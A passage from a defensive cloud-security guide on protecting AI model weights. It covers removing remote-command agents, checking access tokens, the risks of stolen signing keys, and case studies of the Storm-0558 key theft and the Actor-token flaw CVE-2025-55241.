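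The protocol is worth turning on, although Microsoft does not yet support it on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 or with Azure Backup. It protects against hostile code inside the machine but does much less against someone with control-plane access, because the list of approved programs is part of the machine's settings in Azure's management system. It also adds another privileged agent to track, which Ubuntu distributes as a package called azure-proxy-agent (Jehudi, 2025, *Fortifying security for Ubuntu on Azure with Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)*). A user commenting on Shaik's announcement had found that package on a new Ubuntu machine and asked whether Azure had turned it on by default.

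### Taking the agents out

Removing or restricting remote-command agents has drawbacks, but the model servers in the example do one job and rarely need manual repairs, so the company can run them from an image without the agents.

1. Find the agents. Log in to a running model server and list its services, since the console may not show everything, as OMI demonstrated. On Azure, look for walinuxagent, azure-proxy-agent and every installed extension. On AWS, look for amazon-ssm-agent, which comes preinstalled on Amazon Linux, on many Ubuntu versions and on the Amazon Linux images for AWS's managed Kubernetes service, according to AWS's *Find AMIs with the SSM Agent preinstalled*. This step costs only time.

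2. Build an image without them. On Azure, delete the extensions first, then remove the agent package, clear login keys and administrator accounts from the image, and deploy new machines with the agent option turned off. Microsoft's *Disable or remove the Linux Agent from VMs and images* warns that otherwise the platform will try to send extension settings and wait 40 minutes before giving up. On AWS, remove the package and take the Systems Manager permissions away from the machines' role. On Google Cloud, remove the guest agent or turn on OS Login, which makes machines take their login accounts from IAM and ignore keys in the metadata. The company loses password resets and any backup, monitoring or disk encryption that depends on extensions. It also loses the ability to patch a running machine remotely, so it has to replace the fleet from a new image for each update.

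3. Refuse the management calls in the table above. On AWS, an explicit deny covers them. On Azure, take them out of every role that engineers hold, and use Azure Policy to block the extensions the company doesn't need, as Microsoft's *Use Azure Policy to restrict extensions installation on Linux VMs* describes. The price is a harder repair when something breaks. Microsoft calls Run Command one of the only ways to fix a machine with no open login port.

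4. Run a harmless command that must fail. Ask a model server for the date, first as an ordinary engineer and then as an administrator who still has every permission. The first request should fail because of the permission rules. The second should fail because no agent is there to receive it, and if it succeeds, the company has only a permission rule protecting the weights. Test both forms of Run Command on Azure, and repeat the test whenever the image changes. This costs a few false alarms.

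On Azure, step 3 involves finding roles that grant the Run Command permission through wildcards as well as by its exact name. Bataille and colleagues published a script that lists roles with this permission, but it matches only the full name and a wildcard in the last position. It would miss the Owner role, which grants everything with a single asterisk.

They also warn that removing the agent may lead an attacker to copy the disk instead. Copying leaves no trace inside the machine for monitoring software to find, whereas Run Command leaves files and unusual processes. This concern is fair for an ordinary office server but less convincing for the model servers, because an attacker with permission to copy disks could do so whether or not the agent was installed. Removing the agent also forces that attacker to get permission to use the encryption key, which they didn't need with Run Command.

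Some companies will decide they need remote repair. They can give engineers the Run Command permission only for a limited time and after approval, as Bataille and colleagues suggest, and keep the agents up to date. AWS customers can limit commands to machines with a particular tag, according to AWS's *Setting up Run Command*, though anyone who can change tags can change which machines those are. These customers can also remove administrator rights from users of interactive sessions. AWS's *Turn on or turn off ssm-user account administrative permissions* explains how to remove and restore those rights with Run Command, so anyone who has Run Command can undo the restriction.

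A stronger option is GitLink's *amazon-ssm-agent-selinux*, a set of rules for SELinux, the Linux feature that restricts what each program can do. The rules confine SSM Agent even though it runs as root. The developers have tested them only on two versions of Amazon Linux. Administrators also lose root access through the agent, which is a large part of why they wanted the agent.

### What the control plane can put back

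Removing an agent may not last, because the control plane determines which boot disk and startup script the machine uses next. AWS's *How do I install SSM Agent on an Amazon EC2 Linux instance* describes installing the agent on a new machine by adding commands to its startup script. A thief with permission to edit that script can do the same, or skip the agent and have the script copy the weights. A thief could also replace the boot disk with one that contains an agent. On Azure, a tenant can turn off extensions for a machine without removing the agent, but a single management command turns them back on, so this setting shouldn't count as removal.

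Removal therefore works best against stolen customer credentials, as long as those credentials can't be used to change startup scripts, disks or images. Against an intruder in the control plane, it closes the quietest way into a running machine, which is to send the agent an instruction while the model keeps serving users. Without the agent, the intruder has to restart or replace the machine, copy a disk and find the key, or attack the host software. A restart gives the company a chance to notice, but it won't prevent the theft unless the key store releases the key only to machines that prove they booted the approved image.

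The provider itself loses little power, because it still controls the host software. The company's one gain is that its model servers no longer run a root program that the provider can update remotely.

Managed AI services, in which the provider runs the training job or serves the model, don't offer this choice. Attacking Cloud Service Providers' *AI/ML Services Attack Surface*, a chapter of an online security course, explains that the customer's code runs in a project that the provider owns and the customer can't see. The customer can't inspect the machine for agents, build its image or test that a command fails. A company that wants to remove the agents has to rent the machines and run the model on them itself.

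## Find out who can issue a valid token

After the agents are removed, the provider's software still accepts other management calls from anyone who presents valid proof of identity. On Azure, that proof is usually an access token. A thief can steal a token from an engineer's laptop, but someone who can sign tokens can create one in any engineer's name. The company therefore has to find out who holds the signing keys and which services accept tokens signed with them.

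### The parts of a token

Microsoft prints a sample token in its documentation. It is a long string of characters in three parts: a header, a body and a signature. The header and body are encoded but not encrypted, so anyone who has the token can read them. Decoded, the sample includes these fields:

| Field | Value in the sample | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Key identifier (kid) | A random-looking label | The key that signed the token |
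| Issuer (iss) | Microsoft's login service, for one tenant | The system that issued the token |
| Audience (aud) | The ID of one application | The service that should accept it |
| Tenant (tid) | The ID of one organization | The customer the user belongs to |
| User (oid) | The ID of a user named Abe Lincoln | The caller |
| Expiry (exp) | 65 minutes after issue | The time after which services should refuse it |

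The issuer uses a private key to compute the signature from the header and body. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can produce a new one. If a thief changes the user's ID in a stolen token, the signature no longer matches.

### The checks a service should make

The order below follows Microsoft's guide to access tokens, with the final check on permissions from Microsoft's *Secure applications and APIs by validating claims*.

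1. Check the signature. The service uses the key identifier to pick a key from its own copy of the issuer's public keys. If it skips this check, anyone can type out a token by hand and get in.
2. Check that the key may sign for this issuer. Microsoft publishes one list of keys for all tenants and marks each key with the issuer it belongs to. In the guide's example, two keys cover every organization's tenant and a third covers only personal accounts. If the service skips this check, someone with the personal-account key can pose as a company's engineer. Storm-0558's stolen key worked because of this kind of mistake.
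3. Check the issuer and the tenant. The token's issuer must match the key's, the tenant ID must match the one in the issuer's address, and that tenant must own the data. Otherwise an attacker can open an account of their own, obtain a genuine token there and read another customer's files. An old Microsoft directory service failed to check the tenant properly, according to *One Token to rule them all*.
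4. Check the audience. If the service skips this check, any application that an engineer signs in to can pass the engineer's token on to the service that holds the weights.
5. Check the validity period. Without this check, a token left in an old log file works indefinitely.
6. Check that this user and this calling application may do what they ask. Otherwise everyone in the tenant can read the weights, including a test program that people have forgotten about.

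The service checks the signature first because, until it does, the rest of the token is only text the caller supplied. The order of the later checks matters less, provided the service finishes them all before it returns any data.

Microsoft's rules apply to services that customers write, such as an internal tool that hands model checkpoints to engineers. The customer has to make the checks in such a tool itself, and Microsoft offers libraries that handle most of the checking. The rules don't apply to Microsoft's own services. When Azure's storage service receives a token, Microsoft's code makes the checks, and the tenant largely has to trust that they are done well.

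### The reach of a signing key

The identity system checks a user's password and second factor at sign-in and issues a token. After that, services check only the token. Someone with the signing key can forge a token with any user's name and any expiry date, and can include a record of a second-factor check that never happened. Resetting the user's password doesn't help, because the forger never needed it.

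A stolen password opens one user's account until the user changes it, and a second factor may still block the thief. A stolen token works at one service, usually for an hour or so. A stolen signing key lets the thief forge tokens for any user of any service that accepts the key, for as long as the service accepts it. Short token lifetimes don't prevent this, because the thief can sign a new token whenever the last one expires.

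A stolen signing key works until services stop accepting it, which may be long after the provider stops signing with it. In 2023, Storm-0558 used a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Microsoft suggests that services check for changes to its public keys every 24 hours, so a service that follows this advice could accept a withdrawn key for another day, far longer than a thief needs to copy the terabyte.

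The main official advice in the United States comes from NIST, the federal standards agency, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The first draft of *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) proposed that each key cover the smallest reasonable group, such as a single tenant. It also proposed replacing keys shared by many tenants every 30 days and single-tenant keys every three months.

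NIST (2026) published the final version on 15 September 2026. It drops the limits based on the number of tenants, according to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. Providers should use a key for no more than 90 days in high-impact systems, and preferably for less than a year elsewhere. A key that many tenants share in a high-impact system can therefore last three times as long as the draft proposed. That is a step backwards, because a stolen key does the most damage when many tenants accept it. The final version still covers token lifetimes and limits on how providers use signing keys, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026). The draft recommended that tokens last at most an hour, while Microsoft's tokens last a random 60 to 90 minutes by default. The guidance is voluntary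 unless a policy or contract requires it.

The final version also requires providers to isolate the signing keys of moderate- and high-impact systems, for example in hardware that signs tokens without releasing the key. Isolation makes a key much harder to copy, but it helps less against an intruder who controls the program allowed to use the key, because the intruder can have the hardware sign forged tokens for as long as the access lasts. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST warns in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that a compromised signing key makes attacks much harder to detect and deal with, since the forged tokens look legitimate.

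### Microsoft's shared keys and AWS's derived secrets

Microsoft's identity system, Entra ID, signs tokens with any one of a small set of private keys that only Microsoft holds. The services that check tokens need only the public keys, so an intruder who breaks into one of those services doesn't gain the ability to sign tokens. The weakness is that a single private key can sign tokens for every organization's tenant. Microsoft replaces the keys periodically, but its guide to access tokens doesn't give a schedule.

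AWS takes a different approach for calls to its own services. Each access key comes with a secret, and the caller uses that secret to sign every request separately. The caller never sends the secret. As Amazon Pay's *Calculate the Signature* describes, the caller first derives a narrower key from it with HMAC, a function that mixes a secret with a message to produce a value that nobody can compute without the secret:

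```
day key     = HMAC("AWS4" + secret, date)
region key  = HMAC(day key, region)
service key = HMAC(region key, service)
signing key = HMAC(service key, "aws4_request")
signature   = HMAC(signing key, summary of the request)
```

HMAC is one-way, so someone who steals the signing key can't recover the secret from it. The stolen key works only for one principal, service, region and day. The signature also covers the details of the request, so an eavesdropper can't reuse it for a different request. A stolen token, however, works for any request its user is allowed to make to that service. A day's key for the storage service in the right region is still enough to copy the weights if the principal can read the bucket.

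AWS verifies a request by repeating the same calculation, so it also needs the secret or a key derived from it. An intruder who reached AWS's store of secrets could sign as the principals those secrets belong to. Each secret covers only one principal, though, so the intruder would have to steal a great many to get what one of Microsoft's private keys gives.

That advantage is smaller for the example workload, because well-run model servers use temporary credentials for a role instead of long-term access keys. AWS's Security Token Service issues these credentials together with a session token. Other AWS services must have some way to recognize a genuine session token, and whoever controls that mechanism could presumably issue credentials for any role in any account. SigV4a, a variant of AWS's signing method, leaves the region out of the key derivation, according to AWS, so a key derived that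 way isn't confined to one region.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid advise against signing tokens with shared secrets like AWS's in most cases, because both sides must protect the secret and replacing it is more complicated. They accept that the method can limit the damage from a theft if every pair of systems has its own secret. The final guidance offers little help in judging AWS's design because, according to Help Net Security, it mainly covers systems that use asymmetric signatures (a private key to sign and a public key to check).

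Neither design protects the weights from the provider. Microsoft holds the private keys, and AWS holds whatever it needs to check its customers' signatures. Google Cloud also issues access tokens, so a tenant there should ask who holds the signing keys, which services accept them and for how long.

### Rules at sign-in and rules at use

In the typical request that Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe, the user asks a service for something, and the service sends the user to the identity provider. The identity provider applies its sign-in rules and issues a token. The user's software presents the token to the service, which verifies it and applies its own access rules. Someone with a forged token starts at this last step and bypasses the sign-in rules.

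Here is how some common rules would fare if someone forged a token to read the weights:

| The company's rule | When it applies | Effect on a forged token |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers must use a password and a hardware key | Sign-in | None |
| Engineers must sign in again every hour | Sign-in | None |
| Only the model servers' identity may read the bucket | Use | The forger writes a token for that identity |
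| The token must record a second factor | Use | The forger adds the record |
| Requests must come from the company's network | Use | Blocks the forger, unless they are on that network or can change the rule |

A rule checked when a token is used stops a forger only if it depends on something outside the token, such as the caller's network address. Newer defenses that tie a token to a particular device work well against a stolen token, because the thief lacks the device's private key. But if the token itself names the device's key, a forger can name their own key instead. A service avoids this weakness if it checks devices against an approved list that it keeps separately.

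Revocation, which cancels a token before it expires, also takes effect when the token is used. *Access Token Claims Reference* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's statement that a service may reject a token early, for example after a revocation. But the company must notice a forgery before it can revoke the token, and a service that only checks tokens against a list of revoked ones will accept a forged token that nobody has reported.

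A stateful system would resist forgery better. It records every live session on a central server, and services look up each session there. A forged session would have no record, so the lookup would fail unless the intruder could also write to that server. Galluzzo and Regenscheid say that people generally consider such systems more secure, but that they have seemed less practical for large, distributed services and rarely work between organizations. Most cloud services accept signed tokens without a lookup, which is more convenient but leaves them open to forgery.

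### The tenant's own signing key

The tenant may also hold a powerful signing key. Many companies use federated login, in which staff sign in to the company's own identity provider and the cloud accepts a signed statement that they did. In the older standard, Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML), this statement is called an assertion. Whoever has the company's signing key can write an assertion for any of the company's users. The cloud's identity system then issues a genuine token, which passes all six checks above.

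Intruders forged login tokens in the SolarWinds campaign, discovered in December 2020. They spread malware through software from SolarWinds, a supplier to thousands of organizations, including US federal agencies. According to Galluzzo and Regenscheid, they took over administrator accounts on Active Directory Federation Services, Microsoft's software for running federated login, and gained access to the signing certificates. They then forged SAML assertions to get past multifactor authentication and read valuable emails. The signing keys belonged to Microsoft's customers, so the intruders didn't need to break into Microsoft's own signing system.

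The tenant's key has a much smaller reach than a provider's, since it works only for accounts that trust it. But the first attacker, with stolen customer credentials, has a realistic chance of getting it. A company with a terabyte of weights to protect should go through the following steps:

1. List every outside issuer that the cloud accounts accept. The staff login system is the obvious one, but the list may also include Kubernetes clusters, software build services and partner companies.
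2. For each issuer, write down who can use its signing key and who can add or replace an issuer. An administrator who can add an issuer can add one that they control, so this permission is as sensitive as the key.
3. Limit the identities that each issuer can vouch for. The staff login system has no reason to vouch for the model servers' identity. The few administrators who can change access to the weights can have accounts that exist only in the cloud, which a forged assertion from the login system then can't name. They will have another login to manage.
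4. Keep the signing key in hardware that doesn't release it, and replace it on a fixed schedule. After a suspected break-in, replace it at once and make sure that the cloud no longer accepts the old one, since new passwords won't stop a forger.
5. Send bad tokens to every service that the company has written. Try one from another tenant, one for another audience, one that has expired and one with an altered user ID. The service should refuse all four.

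## What the theft of Microsoft's signing key by Storm-0558 showed

In May and June 2023, the group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 forged access tokens with one of Microsoft's signing keys and used them to read email. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector specialists that investigated major cyber incidents. The Board consulted 20 organizations, including Microsoft, and concluded that the intrusion was preventable.

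### Whose mail the group read

Exchange Online is Microsoft's hosted mail service for organizations. According to the Board, the group got into mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts connected with them, at least 391 of which were in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

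The Board ties Storm-0558 to the Chinese government and to espionage. Google's researchers linked at least one entity connected with the group to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. They also linked it to the 2011 theft of secrets from RSA, whose devices generated login codes for tens of millions of people. The Aurora intruders looked for the source code of login systems and for where companies kept the keys behind login cookies. Cloud providers therefore had warning, more than a decade before the theft of Microsoft's key, that attackers wanted their signing keys.

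The stolen key could open essentially any Exchange Online account, so the short list of victims reflects the group's choices. The intrusion came just before Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing in June 2023, and some of the mailboxes belonged to people preparing for it. Microsoft believes the group weighed the information it wanted against the risk of detection.

### How a consumer key opened government mail

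Microsoft runs one identity system for consumer services such as Outlook.com and another, now called Entra ID, for organizations. Each has its own signing keys. Storm-0558 had a consumer key, which should not have worked for State Department accounts.

Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but delayed because it had trouble hardening the consumer key system. It replaced enterprise keys automatically, but consumer keys by hand and at long intervals. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. The decision is understandable, because a botched replacement can lock out millions of users at once and an old key does no visible harm until someone steals it. Microsoft also had no alert to warn the responsible teams about old keys.

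Wiz's *Compromised Microsoft Key* traced the key through archived copies of Microsoft's public key lists. The key's certificate expired on 4 April 2021, but the key stayed on the lists for more than two years afterward. Services that trusted any key on the list did not check the expiry date.

The second failure began when customers asked for applications that could serve both consumers and organizations. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that in September 2018 the company began to publish the public keys for both kinds of account at one shared address. It documented which keys were valid for which accounts but did not update the library that developers used to check signatures. The library therefore confirmed that a signature was genuine without checking that the key was allowed to sign for that kind of account. The mail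 systems switched to the shared address in 2022, and their developers assumed that the library made the full check.

A forged request then went roughly like this:

1. The group wrote a token that named the owner of a mailbox and signed it with the stolen key.
2. It presented the token to Outlook Web Access, the browser version of Microsoft's mail service.
3. The mail software found the matching public key on the shared list, confirmed the signature and let the request in.
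4. The group used that access to get valid Exchange Online tokens, helped by a design flaw in the interface that issued them, and downloaded the mail.

If Microsoft had kept replacing its keys, the 2016 key would not have worked in 2023. If the mail systems had checked which accounts a key could sign for, the stolen key would not have given access to mail at the State Department or any other organization, though it would still have worked on personal accounts.

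The dates also suggest that an intruder can steal a key without knowing what it will later open. If the group took this key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, the key probably opened only consumer accounts until the mistake a year later that made it valuable.

### How the State Department noticed

Microsoft did not detect the forged tokens. A customer did, with a rule it had written itself.

The State Department's security staff collected a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records each access to a mailbox. They had worked out which applications normally opened their mailboxes and written rules to flag anything unusual. One rule, which they called Big Yellow Taxi, raised several alerts on 16 June 2023, a day after the first anomalies. The rule had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

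Microsoft sold that log only with a premium licence, which the State Department had and few if any of the other victims did. The Board adds that the licence alone would not have been enough, because few organizations analyzed so large a log in detail. The State Department's staff had three years' experience tracking unusual mailbox access.

Microsoft had an easier way to spot the forgeries, because the 2016 key was supposed to be inactive and any token signed with it was suspicious. Once Microsoft knew which key to look for, it identified the victims by searching for those tokens. An alert for tokens signed with an inactive key could have exposed the group on its first day. The Board similarly says that Microsoft could probably have detected or stopped the intrusion by checking for tokens that its systems would not have produced.

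Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or infected devices. On its advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent the first two days of its investigation collecting victims' devices, mainly iPhones and iPads, and found nothing useful. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that intruders had taken the department's data two days earlier. Logs later showed access as early as 6 June. Microsoft turned on the premium log for victims who lacked it, but it recorded only new activity, so it could not show them what the group had already read.

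Microsoft emailed Congressman Bacon, telling him to change his password. He suspected a scam and changed it without using the link in the email. A new password doesn't stop someone from forging sign-in tokens with a stolen key, so his account's security depended on Microsoft having withdrawn the key.

### When the key stopped working

In its timeline, the Board says that Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on 24 June. Elsewhere, it says that Microsoft discovered on 26 June that someone was signing tokens with the key, and that by 27 June Microsoft had cleared stored data in other systems to cancel every credential derived from the key. The Board does not explain why Microsoft would have invalidated the key two days before discovering its misuse. It also cites the group's immediate switch to phishing as a sign that both the 24 June action and the one completed by 27 June had worked.

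Microsoft may have blocked the key in stages. The Board's list of repairs covers 24 June to 3 July, and Wiz found the key in an archived copy of Microsoft's public key list from 27 June. The key was gone from the list by 5 July. The Board's figure of at least six weeks' access fits an end date of 26 June or later slightly better than an earlier one, because the first known access was on 15 May. Access may have begun before then, because Microsoft's standard logs went back only 30 days.

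A customer searching its logs for forged tokens should therefore continue past 24 June to at least 5 July, and later for any application that kept its own copy of Microsoft's keys. Wiz warned that such an application would go on accepting tokens signed with the stolen key until it refreshed that copy.

### Nobody has shown how the group got the key

In September 2023, Microsoft said that a consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and that the crash dump had wrongly included the key. The dump had then moved from the isolated signing network to a debugging environment on the corporate network. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer with access to that environment. Microsoft had no logs of the theft but called this the most probable route.

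Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* praised Microsoft for its transparency but complained that the company's explanation raised as many questions as it answered. The explanation was also partly wrong. Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct its public account until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. The correction still names an operational error followed by a compromised engineer's account as the leading hypothesis, although Microsoft has no crash dump to support it.

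Microsoft listed 46 hypotheses in its investigation of the theft, including an insider who stole the key when Microsoft created it and an adversary with a quantum computer able to break the encryption. For each one, teams tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could not happen the same way again, and that Microsoft would now detect it. Nine months later, the investigation was still going on.

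The compromised engineer joined Microsoft through its 2020 purchase of Affirmed Networks. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had broken into the engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer credentials for its corporate network, and the group captured a token from the device and reused it to pose as the engineer. The group was inside the network between April and August 2021. Microsoft considers the two intrusions connected mainly because it knows of no others by the group. The Board found no direct evidence of a link.

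The Board also could not rule out that the group had taken other keys. Nothing Microsoft has published since the Board's report appears to settle how the theft happened. In April 2025, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) still referred to attack methods "that we suspect the actor used". The summary in Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) does not mention the theft.

This limits how much customers can rely on Microsoft's repairs. The company has strengthened its defenses against the route it suspects and several others, but if the group used a route that nobody has thought of, that route may still be open.

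### Which other services trusted the key

The group read email. No public evidence shows it launching machines, copying disks or running commands in a customer's tenant, so the case is not by itself evidence that a stolen signing key leads to stolen model weights. In July 2023, there was a public dispute about how much access the key could have given.

Wiz compared the key with the lists that different types of application used to check tokens, and concluded that the key reached well beyond mail. The services it named included SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams, along with customers' own applications that offered a Microsoft login. Its analysis sorts applications by the accounts they accept. The right-hand column adds illustrations for an AI company:

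| Accounts the application accepts | Did it trust the stolen key? | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Microsoft accounts only | Yes | A public demonstration of the model |
| Personal accounts and any organization's accounts | Yes for personal accounts. For organizations' accounts, only if the developers had left out the check that ties a key to its issuer | A portal for outside researchers |
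| Any organization's accounts | Only if the developers had chosen the wrong key list | A dashboard shared with business partners |
| One organization's accounts | No | An internal tool that gives engineers model checkpoints |

Only applications that used version 2.0 of Microsoft's login protocol were at risk, according to Wiz. Developers had to add the check described in the table's second row themselves, and Wiz feared that many hadn't. Customers would have struggled to detect forged tokens, because a forger makes them offline and leaves no trace in Microsoft's sign-in records. Most applications also didn't log which key had signed a token.

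Microsoft told The Record that many of the claims were "speculative and not evidence-based". It described them to CyberScoop as "hypothetical attack scenarios" and said it had not seen those outcomes in practice. CyberScoop reported that Microsoft's engineers had vetted the research, and Wiz thanked the company's staff for checking its technical accuracy.

Wiz's account of what the key could open and Microsoft's account of what it had seen the group open could both be right. The Board agreed with Wiz, finding that the group could have used the key on other Microsoft applications and on outside ones that relied on Microsoft's login. It also reported that Microsoft was confident, based on its logs and on tracking the group, that the intrusion affected only Exchange Online.

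Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, doubted that the logs could prove this. In CRN's *Wiz CTO*, he argued that such an advanced attacker would have used any additional access it had. The Board's view of the group's restraint suggests otherwise, because using each extra service would have raised the risk of detection. Microsoft's records do little to settle the dispute, since they couldn't show when or how the key left the company.

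### What carries over to model weights

Neither Wiz nor the Board lists Azure's management interface, which copies disks and sends commands to machines, among the services that accepted the consumer key. A company storing model weights on Azure in 2023 therefore had no particular reason to think that this key would have opened its disks. An enterprise signing key would be far more dangerous, because it could sign the Entra ID tokens that Azure usually uses to authenticate management requests.

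The case still bears directly on the example workload because it shows that a state-backed group can obtain a major provider's signing key. The group was also interested in more than mail. According to the Board, it searched internal documents for information about identity systems and Azure service management while it was inside Microsoft's network in 2021. Someone planning to attack a control plane would study the same information, although the Board does not say what the group did with it.

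The time to detection is the most worrying part for anyone guarding model weights. The State Department had an unusually good alarm, but its first warning came a month after the first known access. Copying a terabyte inside a provider's network could take minutes. The alarm helped because the group kept returning for new mail, but someone stealing weights needs to succeed only once, so an alert a month later would reveal the theft too late to prevent it.

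Engineers sometimes email each other passwords, access keys or links to files, and an intruder who reads those messages can use what they contain. A company that treats its email as separate from its model weights should at least make sure that no message contains a credential for the bucket where the weights are stored.

### What the Board asked providers to do

Of the Board's 25 recommendations, those on identity systems matter most here. The Board says that each protection it lists was already used by at least one major provider. Google, for example, had redesigned its system after Operation Aurora to rely as much as possible on tokens that it records when it issues them, and Oracle gave each customer tenant its own pair of keys for signing requests. Microsoft would therefore find it hard to argue that the protections were impractical in 2023, though the Board accepts that they won't suit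 every system.

Microsoft's response is the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program announced in November 2023. Microsoft says that by its November 2025 report, summarized in *Securing our future* (2025), the effort amounted to 35,000 engineers working full time. This figure measures effort and gives little information about results. The progress in the table below is also Microsoft's own account, mostly from its page tracking the initiative, which follows the November report.

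| The Board's recommendation | What went wrong | What Microsoft reports |
|---|---|---|
| Replace signing keys often and automatically, for example monthly | Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys in 2021 | Automatic replacement, with no interval stated |
| Store keys in isolated systems | The key got out by an unknown route | Keys in hardware modules and isolated Windows memory, with about 95% of Entra ID's signing machines on confidential hardware |
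| Check tokens with the same library everywhere | The mail developers relied on a check that the library didn't make | The standard library checks over 94% of Entra ID tokens within Microsoft |
| Limit each key to fewer customers | One key could sign for every consumer | Narrower keys for "many key types", with no figure |
| Compare each token with a record of tokens issued | Exchange Online accepted tokens that Microsoft had never issued | "High coverage for critical tokens", with no figure |

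The Board also suggested that providers add private data to their tokens so that a forgery without it would stand out, but warned that an attacker might notice the data and copy it. It recommended tying tokens to a particular request or session. That helps mainly against stolen tokens, which investigators first suspected in this case, and less against forged ones.

Recording every token is the strongest protection on the list against forgery, but the Board notes that it doesn't work for outside services that use a provider's login. An AI company's own checkpoint tool would therefore still have to rely on the signature.

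Several recommendations concern logs. Providers should log every access to a signing key and keep the logs while the key is in use and for at least two years afterwards. They should also give customers, at no extra charge, logs of all access to their business data, including the provider's own access, and keep those logs for at least six months. If Microsoft had kept such records of access to its signing keys, it might have been able to determine how the 2016 key was stolen.

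### How far Microsoft's changes go

TechTarget reported in September 2024, in its coverage of the first progress report, that Microsoft now generated, stored and automatically replaced signing keys in a hardware security service for its public and US government clouds. Microsoft said that by April 2025 it had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines and was moving Entra ID's signing service too. These steps directly address the suspected crash-dump route, provided the keys never leave the protected systems.

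Microsoft's standard library checked 90% of Entra ID tokens for its own applications in April 2025 and more than 94% by November. This is an improvement, but in 2023 Storm-0558 needed only one mail system with an incomplete check. The percentage counts tokens, so a little-used service with its own faulty code would barely affect it, even if that service held very sensitive data. The 95% figure for signing machines has a similar weakness, because if the remaining machines can use the same keys, an intruder needs access to only one of them.

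Microsoft's *Securing our future* (July 2026) says that the company has isolated 98.7% of the credentials that could let an intruder cross from one Microsoft environment to another, up from about 94% in April 2025. Isolating them addresses the kind of movement that Microsoft suspects took place in 2021, from the corporate network towards the signing keys. The July summary has no new figure for the keys themselves. Microsoft reports that three of the initiative's objectives have reached their targets, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress, but the summary page does not list which ones.

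There is little outside confirmation that Microsoft has improved its security. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to do so. His service on the Board gives his opinion some weight, but he gave it in April 2024, before Microsoft announced the main changes to its keys. The Board asked CISA to verify each year which protections the major providers had adopted, and to publish the results along with the names of any companies that refused to answer.

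Before signing a contract, a company that plans to put model weights on Azure should ask Microsoft how often it replaces the keys that sign tokens for Azure's management interface, and how many tenants each key covers. It should also ask whether the interface checks tokens against a record of those issued, and whether a token signed with a retired key triggers an alert. If Microsoft won't answer, the company should assume that someone who stole one key could forge a request from any of the company's engineers.

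## Allow for flaws in the provider's own services

Storm-0558 needed a stolen signing key to pose as other organizations' users. In July 2025, Dirk-jan Mollema of the firm Outsider Security found that he could do the same with a token Microsoft had issued to his own test tenant, and could act as an administrator in almost any organization that used Entra ID. The flaw was in Microsoft's services, so customers could neither see it nor fix it. It is now listed as CVE-2025-55241 in the CVE catalogue, a public record of known security flaws.

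### One tenant's token worked in the others

Microsoft's services often make requests to each other on a user's behalf. Exchange, for example, can make such a request by presenting an Actor token, an undocumented internal token that lets the holder act as that user. Mollema could obtain one in his test tenant.

Mollema tried the token on Azure AD Graph, an old interface for reading and changing a tenant's directory of users, groups and permissions. The interface did not check whether the token came from the tenant whose directory the caller wanted. He writes in *One Token to rule them all* that he expected a refusal when he addressed a request to a different tenant. Instead he got an error that the user did not exist there, which meant that the interface had accepted the token and looked for the user.

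The usual defenses did not help:

| Defense | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Conditional Access, Entra ID's rules on how and from where people may sign in | Actor tokens bypassed it |
| Short token lifetimes | Actor tokens lasted 24 hours |
| Canceling a suspicious token | Nobody could revoke an Actor token early |
| Watching the logs | Microsoft logged nothing when it issued the token, and the old interface did not log reads |

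Mollema thinks Microsoft's national clouds were probably safe from an attack launched in the public cloud, because they have their own signing keys, but he could not test this.

Many tenants have guest users from other organizations, and the guest records contained enough information for an attacker to impersonate those people in their home tenants. Microsoft's consultants are often guests of its customers, so Microsoft's own tenant would have been among the first compromised. Mollema estimates that an attacker could have gathered what was needed to take over most of the world's tenants within minutes, though he tested the individual steps only in his own tenants.

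### From the directory to the machines

Azure AD Graph doesn't manage machines or disks, so a thief would have needed a few more steps to reach the terabyte of weights. The thief could have impersonated a Global Administrator, who has full control of a tenant's directory, and created a new administrator account. After signing in with that account, the thief could have granted it rights over the company's Azure subscriptions, which contain its machines and disks. The thief could then have made any management call in the company's inventory.

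Reading the directory left no trace in the victim's tenant, but changing it usually did. The audit entry named the impersonated administrator, so it looked like legitimate work, but it gave the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. Mollema published a search for this mismatch, which excludes changes to groups because Microsoft's services make some of those legitimately. The search came out two months after the fix, so a company that had already deleted its July audit logs could not use it.

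Microsoft responded quickly. Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft asked him to stop testing the next day. It fixed the flaw worldwide on 17 July and confirmed the fix on 23 July. On 6 August it stopped customers' applications from obtaining Actor tokens for the old interface. The CVE entry came out on 4 September, and Mollema published his account on 17 September.

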